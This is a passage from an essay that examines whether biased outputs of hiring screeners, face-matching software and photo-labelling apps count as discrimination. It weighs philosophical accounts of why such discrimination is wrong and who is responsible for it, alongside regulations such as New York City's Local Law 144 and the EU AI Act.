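Some states and cities have instead added rules for automated hiring tools. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use them to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. It does not require the tool to pass the four-fifths rule. Employers largely decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The city also lets a vendor supply data pooled from several employers, the method that hid the disparities at pymetrics.

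*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but these deter little if the city seldom finds violations. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies in which the city had found one. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Employers there can't excuse a decision by saying the software made it, but applicants still have to show that discrimination occurred.

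The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers of this software will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The experiment with 528 participants suggests that the oversight duty will achieve little if it only means showing a person the model's recommendation. Employers would also need to check how often reviewers overrule the model, and whether anyone reads the applications it rejects.

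## Do biased outputs count as discrimination?

People who accuse these systems of discrimination mean that the systems treat some people worse because of their race or gender. "To discriminate" can also simply mean to tell things apart, and a photo app discriminates in this neutral sense when it separates beaches from birthdays. The app that filed Jacky Alciné and his friend under "Gorillas" failed to tell people from animals. Face recognition software also fails to tell people apart when it reports a match between two different Black women.

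The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition, roughly that something is discriminatory against a person if it disadvantages them because of a trait they have. The definition leaves open whether the treatment is wrong. A theatre that considers only women for the part of Cleopatra disadvantages male actors because of their sex, and few people would object. An employer who carelessly loses every hundredth application treats those applicants badly but does not discriminate against them.

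Some philosophers define discrimination so that the label is a good but fallible sign of wrongdoing. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, for example, counts an act as discrimination only if it belongs to a widespread pattern that makes such acts harmful or disrespectful. Benjamin Eidelson prefers to separate whether an act is discrimination from whether it is wrong, because people who narrow the definition to exclude acts they find acceptable can bring in moral judgments without defending them. Eidelson's approach is more useful for software because it lets two people agree that a resume ranker discriminates and still argue about how bad that is.

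### Which traits and which disadvantages

Lippert-Rasmussen limits the term "discrimination" to treatment based on socially salient traits, which affect how people treat each other in many parts of life. Without this limit, a restaurant that turned away Scorpios would be discriminating. Race, sex and religion are socially salient, but an unusual combination of letters in a name is not. Some of the differences in how models treat names in the audits may therefore have nothing to do with race. A lower ranking given only because a name is rare in the training text, for example, is not based on the applicant's race.

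On a stricter view, only members of disadvantaged groups can be discriminated against, so the newer chat models that favour Black-sounding names do not discriminate against White applicants. On Lippert-Rasmussen's view they do, because race is a salient trait whichever race someone is. The stricter view fits the most familiar examples, which are mostly about women and minorities. But if a model rejects Todd and accepts Tamika with the same resume because of their apparent races, it seems strained to deny that Todd lost the interview because of his race. Whether his loss is as serious as Tamika's would be in the reverse case is a separate question.

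Discrimination can disadvantage someone in just one part of life. A woman whose employer fires her for being a woman has suffered discrimination even if she finds a better-paid job the next week. A lost interview or an arrest after a false face match therefore counts. Alciné suffered only an insult, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a slur can be discriminatory, so an insulting label can plausibly qualify too.

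### Intention and belief

The hardest part of the definition is "because of". Some philosophers interpret it in terms of motives. On this reading, an employer rejects Jamal because of his race if they think of him as Black and count that against him. The employer does not have to hate Black people, and race does not have to be the main reason. An employer who rejects a White man named Jamal because they mistakenly think he is Black still commits racial discrimination.

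If discrimination requires someone who holds the victim's race against them, none of the three cases clearly qualifies. There is no evidence that anyone at Google wanted the label, or that the developers of face matchers wanted more false positives for Black people. A resume ranker that compares embeddings only calculates cosines. Under this definition, discrimination may have occurred in the captions or hiring decisions that a system learned from, but not in the output.

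Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, argues that intention is the wrong thing to look for. Thomsen interprets "agent" loosely enough to include laws, policies and programs, and compares four programs that screen job applicants. In all four cases women are less likely to get the job:

| What the program uses | The employer wants to avoid hiring women | The employer has no such aim |
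|---|---|---|
| Gender itself | Direct discrimination | Direct discrimination |
| Features that predict performance only because they correlate with gender | Indirect discrimination | Indirect discrimination |

The entries are Thomsen's verdicts on the programs. An employer who sets out to exclude women also discriminates directly in choosing the features, but the two programs in each row work the same way. It would be strange if one discriminated directly and the other only indirectly because their owners had different intentions.

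A policy meant to discriminate can also fail to have a discriminatory effect. In another of Thomsen's examples, a sexist employer prefers applicants with certain schools and hobbies because he expects this to keep women out, but his information is out of date and the policy does not disadvantage women. These examples make a good case that a program can discriminate without anyone intending it, provided that a program can discriminate at all.

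### Whether the result would have differed

The alternative is to interpret "because of" causally. In an earlier paper, *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges* (2015), Thomsen proposes the condition that the person would not have received the different treatment without the trait. This excludes coincidences. If a factory owner draws lots to decide which half of the workers to dismiss, and by chance all those dismissed are women, the owner has not discriminated against women.

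A correspondence audit tests a version of this condition. In the invented ranking from the section on resumes, the same resume scored 0.985 under the name Greg and 0.970 under the name Jamal, so the name caused the difference. Nobody can rerun the 2015 photo app to see how it would have labelled Alciné if he were White. But Kayser-Bril later found that darkening a cartoon character's skin alone often made Google's software add an animal label, which makes it plausible that skin colour mattered in 2015 too.

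For a false face match, the best evidence is statistical. In the British police software test, at a threshold of 0.80, the false match rates were 550 per 10,000 searches for Black people and 4 for White people. If the higher rate only adds false matches and does not prevent any, then

share of false matches due to the higher rate = (550 − 4) / 550 = 99%

The White rate is uncertain, but even if it were ten times as high, the share would be 93 percent. A Black person whom this software falsely matched could therefore say that the false match probably would not have happened to a White person. The figure does not apply to Robert Williams, because a different program matched him.

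Checking whether the result would have been different is still not always a reliable test for discrimination. Suppose a nurse's name lowers her score, but she would have been rejected anyway because she lacks a required licence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example of a man who fires a woman because of her sex, when a senior manager would have fired her anyway for leaking trade secrets. Most people would still call this sex discrimination. Applying the test to the nurse's score instead of her rejection solves the problem in her case, since her name did lower the score.

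Causes that are too remote also satisfy the condition. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of her religion might have accepted her if her grandparents had not passed that religion on to her parents. But it would be odd to say that he rejected her because of her grandparents' teaching.

The philosopher Lily Hu raises a deeper objection, that someone has to decide what else changes along with the trait. Her objection applies to names. Suppose Jamal had been White. If he kept his name, he would still score 0.970, and his race would have made no difference. If he had a name more common among White men, such as Greg, he would score 0.985, and his race would have made a difference. To choose between these comparisons, we must already have decided whether penalizing someone for their name amounts to penalizing them for their race, which is what we were using the comparison to find out.

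When asking whether a model would treat an applicant of another race differently, it seems right to let the name change too. American parents' choices of names differ by race, so employers and models can infer race from a name. An audit can't settle whether this argument is right, and the argument is weaker when a model reacts to how common a name is, as Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models may have done.

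### Direct and indirect discrimination

Suppose a factory owner installs assembly lines that only people at least 175 centimetres tall can operate, and dismisses everyone shorter. *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges* calculates from typical heights in northern Europe and North America that about 92 percent of women and 24 percent of men would be too short. Cases like this are standard examples of indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone disadvantages one group. It is not direct discrimination against women, because the owner never considered anyone's sex. Philosophers disagree about well-justified rules, such as a height limit that firefighting really requires. Some say the justification means there is no discrimination, and others say it makes the discrimination acceptable.

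One way to distinguish direct from indirect discrimination is to look at how the trait leads to the disadvantage. Discrimination against a woman is direct if she is disadvantaged because she is represented as a woman, and indirect if she is disadvantaged only because of her height. This test works well for written rules, which anyone can read, and fairly well for people, who can be questioned. It works poorly for learned systems because nobody wrote the rule that connects the input to the result.

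The face matcher is most like the height limit because it applies one threshold to everyone and has no category for race. The photo app also treated every picture the same way, but it may have responded to skin colour, which is much more closely tied to race than height is to sex. Calling this indirect discrimination is defensible but understates the link to race.

Resume screening is the hardest case. A chat model receives the same instructions for every applicant, which suggests indirect discrimination. But when Karvonen and Marks edited the race direction in several models, most of the gap disappeared, whether the cue for race was a name or a historically Black college. This is fairly good evidence that both cues affected decisions through a shared internal marker of race. If that marker counts as a representation, these models discriminated directly against White applicants, although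 nobody had programmed them to.

Direct discrimination is not necessarily the larger effect. Thomsen makes this point with two artificial programs in which every feature runs from 0 to 1 and gender is 1 for women:

score in program 1 = 100 × ordinary feature + 2 × gender

score in program 2 = 100 × ordinary feature + 5,000 × proxy for gender

Program 1 uses gender directly, but gender can never change a score by more than 2 points. If women average 0.6 on the proxy in program 2 and men average 0.4, their scores differ by an average of 1,000 points. An employer who checks only whether a program has access to gender would misjudge which of the two is less harmful.

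### Proxies as a third kind of discrimination

Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025), argue that direct and indirect discrimination do not cover every case. In a hypothetical world where every woman is under 175 centimetres and every man is taller, an employer fires everyone under 175 centimetres without thinking about sex. This does not look like direct discrimination, because the decision does not involve representing anyone as a woman. It does not look like ordinary indirect discrimination either, because the rule affects all the women and none of the men, as a ban on women would.

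Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen call this third kind "non-direct" discrimination. They argue that it best describes prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination through proxies and also covers some cases of implicit bias. One such case might be a manager who reacts badly to an accent without thinking about the speaker's race. In the legal study *Discriminación algorítmica*, Capellà Ricart (2024) likewise argues that a choice between direct and indirect discrimination is inadequate for algorithms.

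The argument is convincing for a perfect proxy, but real proxies are rarely perfect. Names, for example, are only a rough guide to race. The third kind therefore contains few real cases if it is limited to perfect proxies. Including imperfect ones would require a threshold for how good a proxy must be, since the ordinary height limit already affects 92 percent of women.

This is harder to settle because earlier work defines "proxy" and "proxy discrimination" in various ways (Tschantz, 2022). In *Learning to Discriminate*, a chapter about software that predicts reoffending, Davies and Douglas (2020) call a set of features a perfect proxy for race if adding race would not change anyone's risk classification. Features could meet that condition without revealing everyone's race, so a perfect proxy in this sense need not affect every member of one group and nobody else.

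The existing categories may also be flexible enough to make a third category unnecessary. Davies and Douglas distinguish two meanings of treating someone worse "on the basis of race". The first is that the concept of race plays a part in the process, which it doesn't have to when software uses a proxy. The second is that race itself plays a part. On the second reading, using a perfect proxy is direct discrimination if a person's race causes the features that make up the proxy.

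*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts and Binns, 2024) notes that recent scholarship suggests direct discrimination under European law may apply to various algorithmic decisions. According to slides from the London barristers at Blackstone Chambers, direct discrimination in EU law requires no intention and covers implicit bias, unlike disparate treatment in American law. Whether discrimination is direct or indirect matters because employers can try to justify indirect discrimination but usually not direct discrimination.

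Thomsen would classify the same proxy cases as indirect discrimination, reasoning that a program which uses only correlated features does not use the trait itself. So those who think two categories are enough disagree on which one applies. This gives some support to Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, but a vague boundary between two categories does not prove that there is a third. Treating proxies as a matter of degree seems simpler. The more closely a feature tracks race, and the less it otherwise contributes to the decision, the more its use resembles direct discrimination. A separate category would still need a boundary on each side, and a rule on whether employers can justify discrimination that falls within it.

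### Outputs and their use

Thomsen also argues that an output often disadvantages no one by itself. For example, a program might use gender and ethnicity to diagnose a dangerous disease more accurately. When doctors treat the people it identifies as ill, every group benefits. The same predictions would lead to harm in a dictatorship that kills women and ethnic minorities who test positive, because people there use them differently.

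Thomsen concludes that such a program discriminates between groups but not against any of them. Similarly, a gym discriminates between men and women if it gives them separate, equally good changing rooms, but against women if their room is worse. Predictions of reoffending are similar to the program, because a court can use a high score to keep someone in prison longer or to offer them extra help. Any discrimination against a group then lies in how people use the prediction.

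However, Thomsen accepts that a program can be said to disadvantage an ethnic group if it hands out a benefit and sets a higher threshold for that group than for another. The diagnosis example also assumes that using group membership makes the predictions better for everyone. Giving the same work history a lower score under the name Jamal does not make the assessment more accurate, and a false face match is an error, so both outputs are defective before anyone uses them.

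Still, the distinction between output and use works fairly well for both image recognition and resume screening. A false match that an officer checks and discards does the innocent person little harm, while one that leads to an arrest can put them in jail for months. A low resume score has no effect if the recruiter reads every application without seeing the score. One could object that a biased score disadvantages the applicant just by exposing them to a risk, which seems reasonable if the employer is likely to follow the score. If the employer's system automatically rejects everyone below a threshold, the output and its use are nearly the same.

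The photograph label is a harder case for Thomsen because Alciné saw it in his own album, without any official or recruiter having to act on it. Thomsen could reply that displaying a label is itself a use. Google's Nest camera made a similar error, but the company fixed it before release, so it insulted no customers. The harm also depended on history. In a society where nobody had ever compared Black people to apes, "Gorillas" would have been a silly mistake, like labeling dogs as horses.

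This reply is consistent with the distinction but weakens the conclusion people usually draw from it. If showing the label counts as use, then Google built that use into the product, and no later decision-maker could have prevented the harm. Focusing on how people use outputs is good advice for courts and employers, but the developer of a photo app or public chatbot has to get the output itself right.

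### The sceptical view

A sceptic can accept all the measurements in the audits and still deny that a model discriminates. On this view, to discriminate is to hold a trait against someone, and a model does not do that because it has no beliefs about Black people, no dislike of them and no idea that it is rejecting a person. A thermometer that read two degrees too low on dark skin would be faulty but not prejudiced, though a hospital that knew about the fault and kept using the thermometer on Black patients might be discriminating. The sceptic therefore finds the term "algorithmic discrimination" confusing, because it covers both a human act and a statistical defect.

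Eidelson's account of discrimination also supports the sceptic, because it limits discrimination to cases in which someone represents the victim as having a trait and counts that trait as a reason to treat them worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eidelson makes two arguments against a purely causal definition. The first is that it would include far too much. A government that fails to increase funding for middle schools leaves already disadvantaged groups further behind, but few people would call this discrimination. The second is that it loses sight of the central cases, in which someone acts out of hatred or contempt.

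Someone who doubts that biased outputs count as discrimination does not have to defend biased software. A government can have good reasons to prohibit a practice that harms one group even if "discrimination" is the wrong word for it. Engineers may also find "the false positive rate is higher for Black women" more useful than "the software is racist", because it specifies what to measure.

Implicit bias is a problem for this view. A manager may sincerely believe in equal treatment and still read Jamal's resume less generously without noticing. Most people would call this discrimination, although the manager has no hostile intention. If they are right, a model's lack of hostility cannot be what rules out discrimination. Eidelson answers that the manager's perception of Jamal as Black still works as a reason, even if the manager is unaware of it. But this makes the manager more like the chat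 models in which an internal marker of race changed the decision. The remaining difference is that the manager has a mind. Implicit bias shows that discrimination does not require conscious intention, but leaves open whether it requires a mind.

Institutional discrimination is a better test of that further claim, because a rule has no mind. *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges* describes a council that sends every child to a school near home. Black children mostly live near the worse schools, so they tend to get a worse education even though the same rule applies to everyone. The paper also quotes the philosopher Gertrude Ezorsky, who defines institutional discrimination as using a selection procedure that is unbiased in itself but disproportionately harms minorities or women. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (2022) applies structural theories of racism to software. These theories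 explain racism by unequal power between groups, not only by individual choices and bad intentions.

The sceptic can reply that the council's policy is unjust but not discriminatory. Much of the disagreement is then about the word "discriminatory". Davies and Douglas offer a sensible compromise. They call a tool discriminatory only in a derivative sense, meaning that using it for its purpose would be discriminatory because of how it works. They do not regard the software itself as an agent that can act wrongly. On this view, the sceptic can be right about the thermometer, but the hospital's use of it is still more than a technical matter.

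The compromise also deals better with software that copies people's past decisions. Suppose a manager spent twenty years rejecting Black applicants because of their race. After the manager retires, the company, unaware of the motive, trains a program on those decisions, and the program keeps rejecting Black applicants at the same rate. The company plausibly discriminates by using the program, even though nobody there now holds the applicants' race against them. A strict sceptic would have to say, less believably, that the discrimination stopped when the manager left.

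## What would make such discrimination wrong, and who answers for it

The company that keeps copying its retired manager's rejections may be discriminating, but that doesn't explain why what it does is wrong. Philosophers give four main explanations of why discrimination is wrong, which are that it harms people, disrespects them, demeans them, or keeps their group below others. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, doubts that any single explanation is enough, and thinks that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain ordinary direct discrimination. This doubt seems justified, because the explanations lead to different conclusions about a "Gorillas" label, a false face match and a resume score that falls because of a name.

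### Harm

On the harm account, making someone worse off always counts against an act, and discrimination is wrong because it deprives people of jobs, freedom or peace of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of this account, including Lippert-Rasmussen, give extra weight to harm to people who are already undeservedly badly off.

The harm is easiest to see in a false match. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after one. The photograph label did less harm, though it may have hurt people besides the two in the pictures. Thomsen (*Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*) lists stigma, lost trust and lost self-esteem among the likely effects when people learn that a system treats their group worse.

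Thomsen does not think unequal error rates are bad in themselves. Suppose a cancer test is right for 99 percent of the majority and 95 percent of a minority, and nobody can improve it for the minority. Equalising the rates would then require misdiagnosing more of the majority, which helps no one. The test harms the minority only if the developers could have done better for them. By this standard, the British police software's false matches were avoidable once a replacement that made no errors on the same test photographs was ready to use, if not earlier.

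A name-based score is harder to condemn, because an employer with ten interview slots turns away the same number of people whichever names it prefers. Thomsen calls this the "Musical chairs" objection and answers that the same rejection harms some people more than others. Suppose 100 interviews go to White applicants instead of equally good Black ones, and losing an interview harms the Black applicants 1.5 times as much on average because they have smaller savings. The number of rejections stays the same, but the total harm rises by as much as if 50 more White applicants had lost interviews. This explains why it can matter which group a bias favors. But it makes the wrong depend on savings, so a rich Black applicant who lost an interview to a poor White one because of a name would have no complaint on this ground.

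The account also has trouble with discrimination that harms nobody. Suppose a manager fires a woman out of sexism, she finds a better-paid job, and no one ever learns his motive. He still seems to have wronged her. One reply, which is hard to accept, is that he has a bad character but his act was permissible. Another is that we should follow a rule against all discrimination, because people who decide case by case will misjudge which cases are harmless. That reply works well for hiring software, since no employer can follow thousands of rejected applicants to find out how they fared.

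### Disrespect

Larry Alexander, an early defender of the disrespect account, held that discrimination is wrong because it rests on a false belief that some people have less moral worth. Lippert-Rasmussen objects by imagining that animals and humans have equal moral status and that two experimenters perform the same painful tests on animals. One falsely believes that animals matter less, while the other believes that they matter equally. The first is not more disrespectful than the second, so the false belief can't be what makes the tests disrespectful.

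Benjamin Eidelson's version avoids relying on false beliefs:

1. Everyone's interests have equal weight unless there is a good reason to depart from this.
2. Respecting people means making an effort to find out their interests and giving them that weight in decisions.
3. Someone's race or sex is normally no reason to count their interests for less.
4. Anyone who discounts a person's interests on that ground therefore disrespects them, even if no harm follows.

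Software doesn't weigh anyone's interests, so on this account only the people who build or use it can be at fault. Thomsen thinks accounts that depend on a discriminator's mental state are likely to fit automated systems poorly. This one still gives sensible results in some cases. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and the officers who arrested him anyway gave little weight to his interest in staying free. To call that racial disrespect, we would need reason to think they would have checked more carefully for a White suspect. Google may have done limited testing of its photo app because it gave less thought to Black users, or only because it was in a hurry. The same doubt applies to an employer that never checks whether names affect its screener's results.

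The most difficult case for an account based on disrespect is a careful developer. Suppose a company tests its screener thoroughly and fixes every bias it finds, but misses one. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name cannot complain of disrespect, since nobody discounted her interests, but she still seems to have a complaint. Alexander later abandoned the account for a different reason. He came to think that motives determine how much we should blame people, not whether their acts were permissible.

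### Whether a label can demean when nobody meant it

Deborah Hellman argued in a 2008 book that drawing a distinction between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, which depends on what the distinction expresses in its social context. Reinhardt applies this view to algorithms in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* and retells an example Hellman took from Nelson Mandela. Prisons in apartheid South Africa gave Black prisoners short trousers and White and Asian prisoners long ones. Shorts were practical in the heat, but they marked grown men as boys. On Hellman's account, a distinction can demean people even if nobody intends it to and the people demeaned don't feel demeaned or even know about it.

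Hellman adds that an act demeans someone only if it has the power to put them down, which usually requires the person acting to have higher status. An employee who spits at the boss insults the boss without demeaning them. Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality*, replies that whether the act demeans the boss depends on more than their jobs. A White employee who spits at a Black boss in front of White colleagues can lower the boss's social standing, because the act draws on the history between the two groups.

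History gives the "Gorillas" label both its insulting meaning and its force, because people have long used the comparison to treat Black people as less than human. Google, whose app sorts millions of people's photographs, also has more than enough power to satisfy Hellman's condition. On her account, the label demeaned Alciné even though nobody at Google seems to have wanted it.

The usual counterexample to the view that discrimination is wrong because of the message it expresses is a tourist who uses a slur without knowing what it means. If the slur hurts no one and the tourist had no way of knowing better, it is hard to say what the tourist did wrong. If it does hurt someone, or the tourist should have known, then harm or disrespect explains why the act was wrong, and the message seems to add nothing to that explanation.

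The objection seems half right. The message explains why the label hurt and why Google should have guarded against this mistake more carefully than against confusing dogs with horses. But if the app had applied the label and deleted it before anyone looked, it is hard to say whom that would have wronged. So a label can demean without anyone meaning it to, but much of the wrong comes from the hurt it causes and the carelessness behind it. Some defenders of Hellman's approach say the message is whatever attitude an observer could reasonably attribute to those responsible. For the 2015 label, that would be indifference rather than contempt.

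The account explains less in the other two cases. A false match on an officer's screen expresses little about anyone's worth, although a careless arrest may express more. An applicant never sees that a resume scored 0.970 instead of 0.985. Reinhardt thinks hidden distinctions can demean too, but it is unclear what such a small difference in cosine similarity expresses.

### Unequal social standing

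For Moreau, discrimination wrongs people when it fails to treat them as equals, and demeaning them is only one way of failing to do so. Much of her account concerns social subordination, in which one group has lower standing than another across many parts of life. Members of the lower-standing group usually have less power and authority, including the authority to be believed. Others associate them with bad qualities. Ordinary practices suit the dominant group so well that everyone else's needs look abnormal. Discrimination can also wrong people by denying them a good they need to participate as equals, or by forcing them to treat a trait such as race as a burden whenever they make a choice.

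This account covers all three cases better than the others. The label repeats an old stereotype. Face software that works best on light skin makes one group's faces the norm. A suspect who says "that isn't me" needs the authority to be believed. A job is plausibly a good that people need to participate as equals, and an applicant who wonders whether to shorten her name on a resume is treating her race as a disadvantage.

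However, a bad pattern does not show that every contribution to it is wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Moreau on Discrimination*, compares discrimination with global warming, which is bad even though a single flight makes no noticeable difference. A discriminatory act may even weaken the pattern, as an outrage in the last days of apartheid might if it turned people against the system. The 2015 label might be a mild example, if the publicity made companies more careful. Alciné would still have had a complaint that Moreau's account of subordination doesn't easily explain.

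### Small gaps and many applicants

The comparison with flights matters most in hiring, where the gaps are often only one to three percentage points. Before anyone applies, such a gap is a slight disadvantage to every applicant in the group. After the decisions are made, some applicants have lost an interview because of it, though most have lost nothing.

If a platform handles 350 million applications a year and a tenth come from Black applicants, a one-percentage-point drop in their interview rate means 350,000 fewer interviews. The argument that each contribution to this loss is too small to matter may hold for one recruiter with a slight preference. It is much weaker for a developer whose model screens for thousands of employers, because the developer controls a large part of the total and can change it with one update.

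In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that justice concerns individuals rather than group averages, and that losing one benefit is not unjust if benefits and burdens are justly distributed overall. Few people would call the overall distribution between Black and White Americans just, so the argument does little to justify a gap against Black applicants. It also suggests that an average gap of zero does not show that screening is just if names still decide who gets interviews. A small gap is a minor wrong compared with 17 months in jail, but it is serious enough that developers have a duty to look for it.

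### Gaps that favour Black or female candidates

Most of the newer chat models in the 14-model name audit slightly favored Black and female candidates. The preference was much larger in one test by Karvonen and Marks, where GPT-4o advanced candidates with Black-sounding names twice as often as those with White-sounding names.

Moreau describes a view, which some legal scholars find in American constitutional law, that discrimination is wrong because it classifies people by an irrelevant trait. On this view, rejecting a White applicant because of race is wrong for the same reason as rejecting a Black one, even if it doesn't lower White people's social standing. Eidelson's account supports the same conclusion, since a candidate called Todd has as much interest in a job as one called Tamika, and his race is no reason to count that interest for less.

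The Supreme Court took a similar position in 2009. *What is Indirect Discrimination?* recounts how New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' test because it wanted to avoid indirect discrimination. White firefighters who had done well sued, and the court ruled five to four that the city had discriminated against them because of race, whatever its motives.

The opposing argument is that a gap against Black applicants adds to a long history of lost callbacks and lower standing, while an equal gap against White applicants does not. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* proposes judging an algorithm by whether its use worsens or reduces racial inequality, rather than by whether its rates are equal across groups. By that test, a modest preference for Black candidates could be an improvement. Hellman's and Moreau's accounts also give less reason to condemn such a preference, since losing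 an interview to Tamika does not mark Todd as inferior.

This is a good reason to think that one gap is worse than the other, but the other still does harm, since Todd lost an interview because of his race. The argument also depends on the job. Models rated women higher for teaching posts in Texas, but most teachers are already women, so the preference probably did little for women's standing and may have repeated a stereotype about who should teach.

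These gaps also differ from an affirmative action policy, which has a purpose, limits and someone who can defend it or end it. Nobody chose these gaps, and their size can change a great deal when the prompt describes the company. They are a poor remedy for past injustice because the post-trained models that favoured women and Black candidates chose disabled candidates less often on average, and some models that favoured women for jobs recommended lower salaries for them.

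A gap is not excusable just because nobody chose it, since nobody chose the 2015 label either. An employer who would fix an accidental three-point gap against Black applicants should also fix one against White applicants, even if the first is more urgent. Moreau holds that direct discrimination can wrong someone and still be justified overall. An employer might therefore be able to defend a deliberate preference for a disadvantaged group, but could not defend an accidental gap in the same way.

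### Accurate statistics and past injustice

Sometimes group membership really does predict what an employer wants to know. Suppose 80 percent of applicants from a rich neighbourhood and 70 percent of those from a poor one can do a job. A skills test passes 90 percent of the people who can do it and 20 percent of those who can't. Among applicants who pass,

share who can do the job = 0.9 × p / (0.9 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p))

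where p is the share in their neighbourhood who can do it. The result is 95 percent for the rich neighbourhood and 91 percent for the poor one. After a second, independent test of the same quality, the figures are 98.8 and 97.9 percent. The neighbourhood remains accurate evidence, but it matters less and less as the employer learns about the applicant. An employer who uses it instead of a second test saves the cost of the test at the expense of good applicants from the poor neighbourhood.

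An accurate statistic seems to wrong a job applicant most clearly when the employer could easily have got better evidence and didn't bother. Using statistics can't be wrong in general, because exam grades are also only statistical evidence. Moreau adds that even a true generalisation can help keep a group down if it makes the group's position look so natural that nobody thinks it needs justifying.

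Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives a different reason to distrust accurate data. One of her examples is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who is more likely than average to die in the coming year. A life insurer who charges her an accurate price makes her pay for the abuse. The argument has four steps:

1. Injustice leaves accurate traces, such as Amy's higher risk of death or the poor skills of someone whose school got too little money.
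2. A company that bases a decision on the injustice or its immediate effects involves itself in that injustice, as a bystander does not.
3. If the decision also deepens the victim's loss, the company has compounded the injustice through its own act.
4. This is a moral reason against the decision, although other reasons can outweigh it.

Employers have good reasons to want skilled staff, so Hellman accepts that her principle may help only applicants who are just behind their competitors. Acting on the principle sometimes requires a law, because an insurer who charged Amy the normal price might lose customers to cheaper rivals. She cites a count of 42 American states that prohibit at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, Hellman proposes a related test, in which courts ask why sex predicts the trait in question and presume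 against using sex as a predictor if past injustice is the likely reason.

The argument applies well to face searches of mugshots. If police have arrested Black people more often than their conduct justified, the database contains too many of them, and every search exposes them to false matches. The argument applies less well to names. If two resumes are identical except for the name, a lower score for the one labeled Jamal is an error rather than an accurate measure of the effects of injustice. Nor does the argument support a bonus for Black-sounding names on identical resumes, since there are no weaker skills to make allowances for.

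In *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms*, Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023) summarise a reply by Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues that acts that compound injustice are often wrong because they are disrespectful or because they place a disproportionate burden on a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged. He does not attribute their wrongness to a duty to avoid compounding injustice.

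One way to test this is to compare two applicants with equally poor skills. One went to a school that the state unjustly underfunded, and an earthquake destroyed the other's school. If an employer should make the same allowance for both, injustice isn't what matters. Hellman admits that there may also be a reason to avoid compounding misfortune. This weakens her claim that injustice is special, but not her practical point that more accurate data will not remove every moral objection to a decision.

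### Developers, vendors, employers and reviewers

Moreau separates responsibility for the costs of discrimination from culpability, or deserving blame for it. A vendor might owe compensation for a bias it could not have found, for example, without deserving any blame. Who deserves blame depends largely on what each party could have changed:

| Party | What it controls | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
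| Developer | Training data and tests before release | Google released photo labels after too little testing, according to two former employees |
| Vendor | Default settings and audits | A pooled audit hides disparities at particular employers |
| Employer, shop or police force | Whether to use the software, the threshold and staff training | Rite Aid did not teach employees that alerts could be wrong |
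| Reviewer | The individual case | Officers arrested Trevis Williams despite an eight-inch difference in height |

Sharing blame does not reduce it. If an arrest required both a careless developer and a careless detective, each can be fully to blame. Hellman makes a similar point about an employer who rejects someone with a poor education. The state that underfunded the school is more responsible, but the employer chose the hiring criteria and so bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice. An employer who buys a biased screener is in a similar position. The recruiter who reviews the screener's recommendations often has the least power. The 528 participants in the experiment tended to follow biased advice, so an employer can't shift the blame by having a hurried recruiter make the final decision.

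When nobody knows about a bias, the main issue is whether someone should have looked for it. Moreau treats much discrimination, direct and indirect, as a form of negligence. Thomsen adds that we can reasonably demand only that developers minimise harm as well as they can with limited information.

Once an organisation knows its system is biased, leaving the bias in place is a decision. British police leaders made that decision when they returned to a match threshold at which they knew the software was biased. Crime victims had a real interest in the leads this recovered, but the published figures don't show whether that was reason enough. Eidelson thinks it is worse to defy an equality one accepts than to act on an honest mistake. An organisation that professes equal treatment but knowingly fails to make a cheap repair comes close to such defiance.

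An employer who learns that its screening tool favours Black or female candidates and keeps the same settings has adopted that gap, and can also no longer use the excuse that nobody chose it.

Some ways of correcting bias raise the New Haven problem again. Thomsen expects that minimising harm will often require treating groups differently, and setting a lower threshold for one race would do that. Editing the race direction in a model, as Karvonen and Marks did, mostly avoids the problem because it gives neither group a bonus.

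### Less biased than the people it replaces

Employers can defend an imperfect screener by pointing out that human recruiters are worse. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen note that people may judge others more harshly because of race or gender, or because they themselves are hungry or tired. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, mentions the promise that predictive tools will avoid many recurring human mistakes. Thomsen compares a program with its alternatives, including human judgment, and says it causes harm if we could do better without it.

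The defence can be a good one. In the audits, GPT-5.4-mini treated Black and White names far more equally than large employers did. If the only options were the software and those employers, and the results carried over to real hiring, rejecting the software would preserve more discrimination than it prevented.

But employers usually have more than two options. Suppose Black applicants lose 105 interviews with human recruiters, 40 with a screener, and five with the same screener after an inexpensive repair. The improvement over recruiters justifies switching to the screener, but it doesn't justify the 35 avoidable losses that an employer causes by skipping the repair.

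A model that treats applicants better than human recruiters do on average can still harm people whom the recruiters would have treated well. For example, it may reject applicants because their names are rare, and if many employers use the same model, all of them may reject those applicants. An employer comparing the model with its recruiters should therefore look at who is harmed as well as how many.

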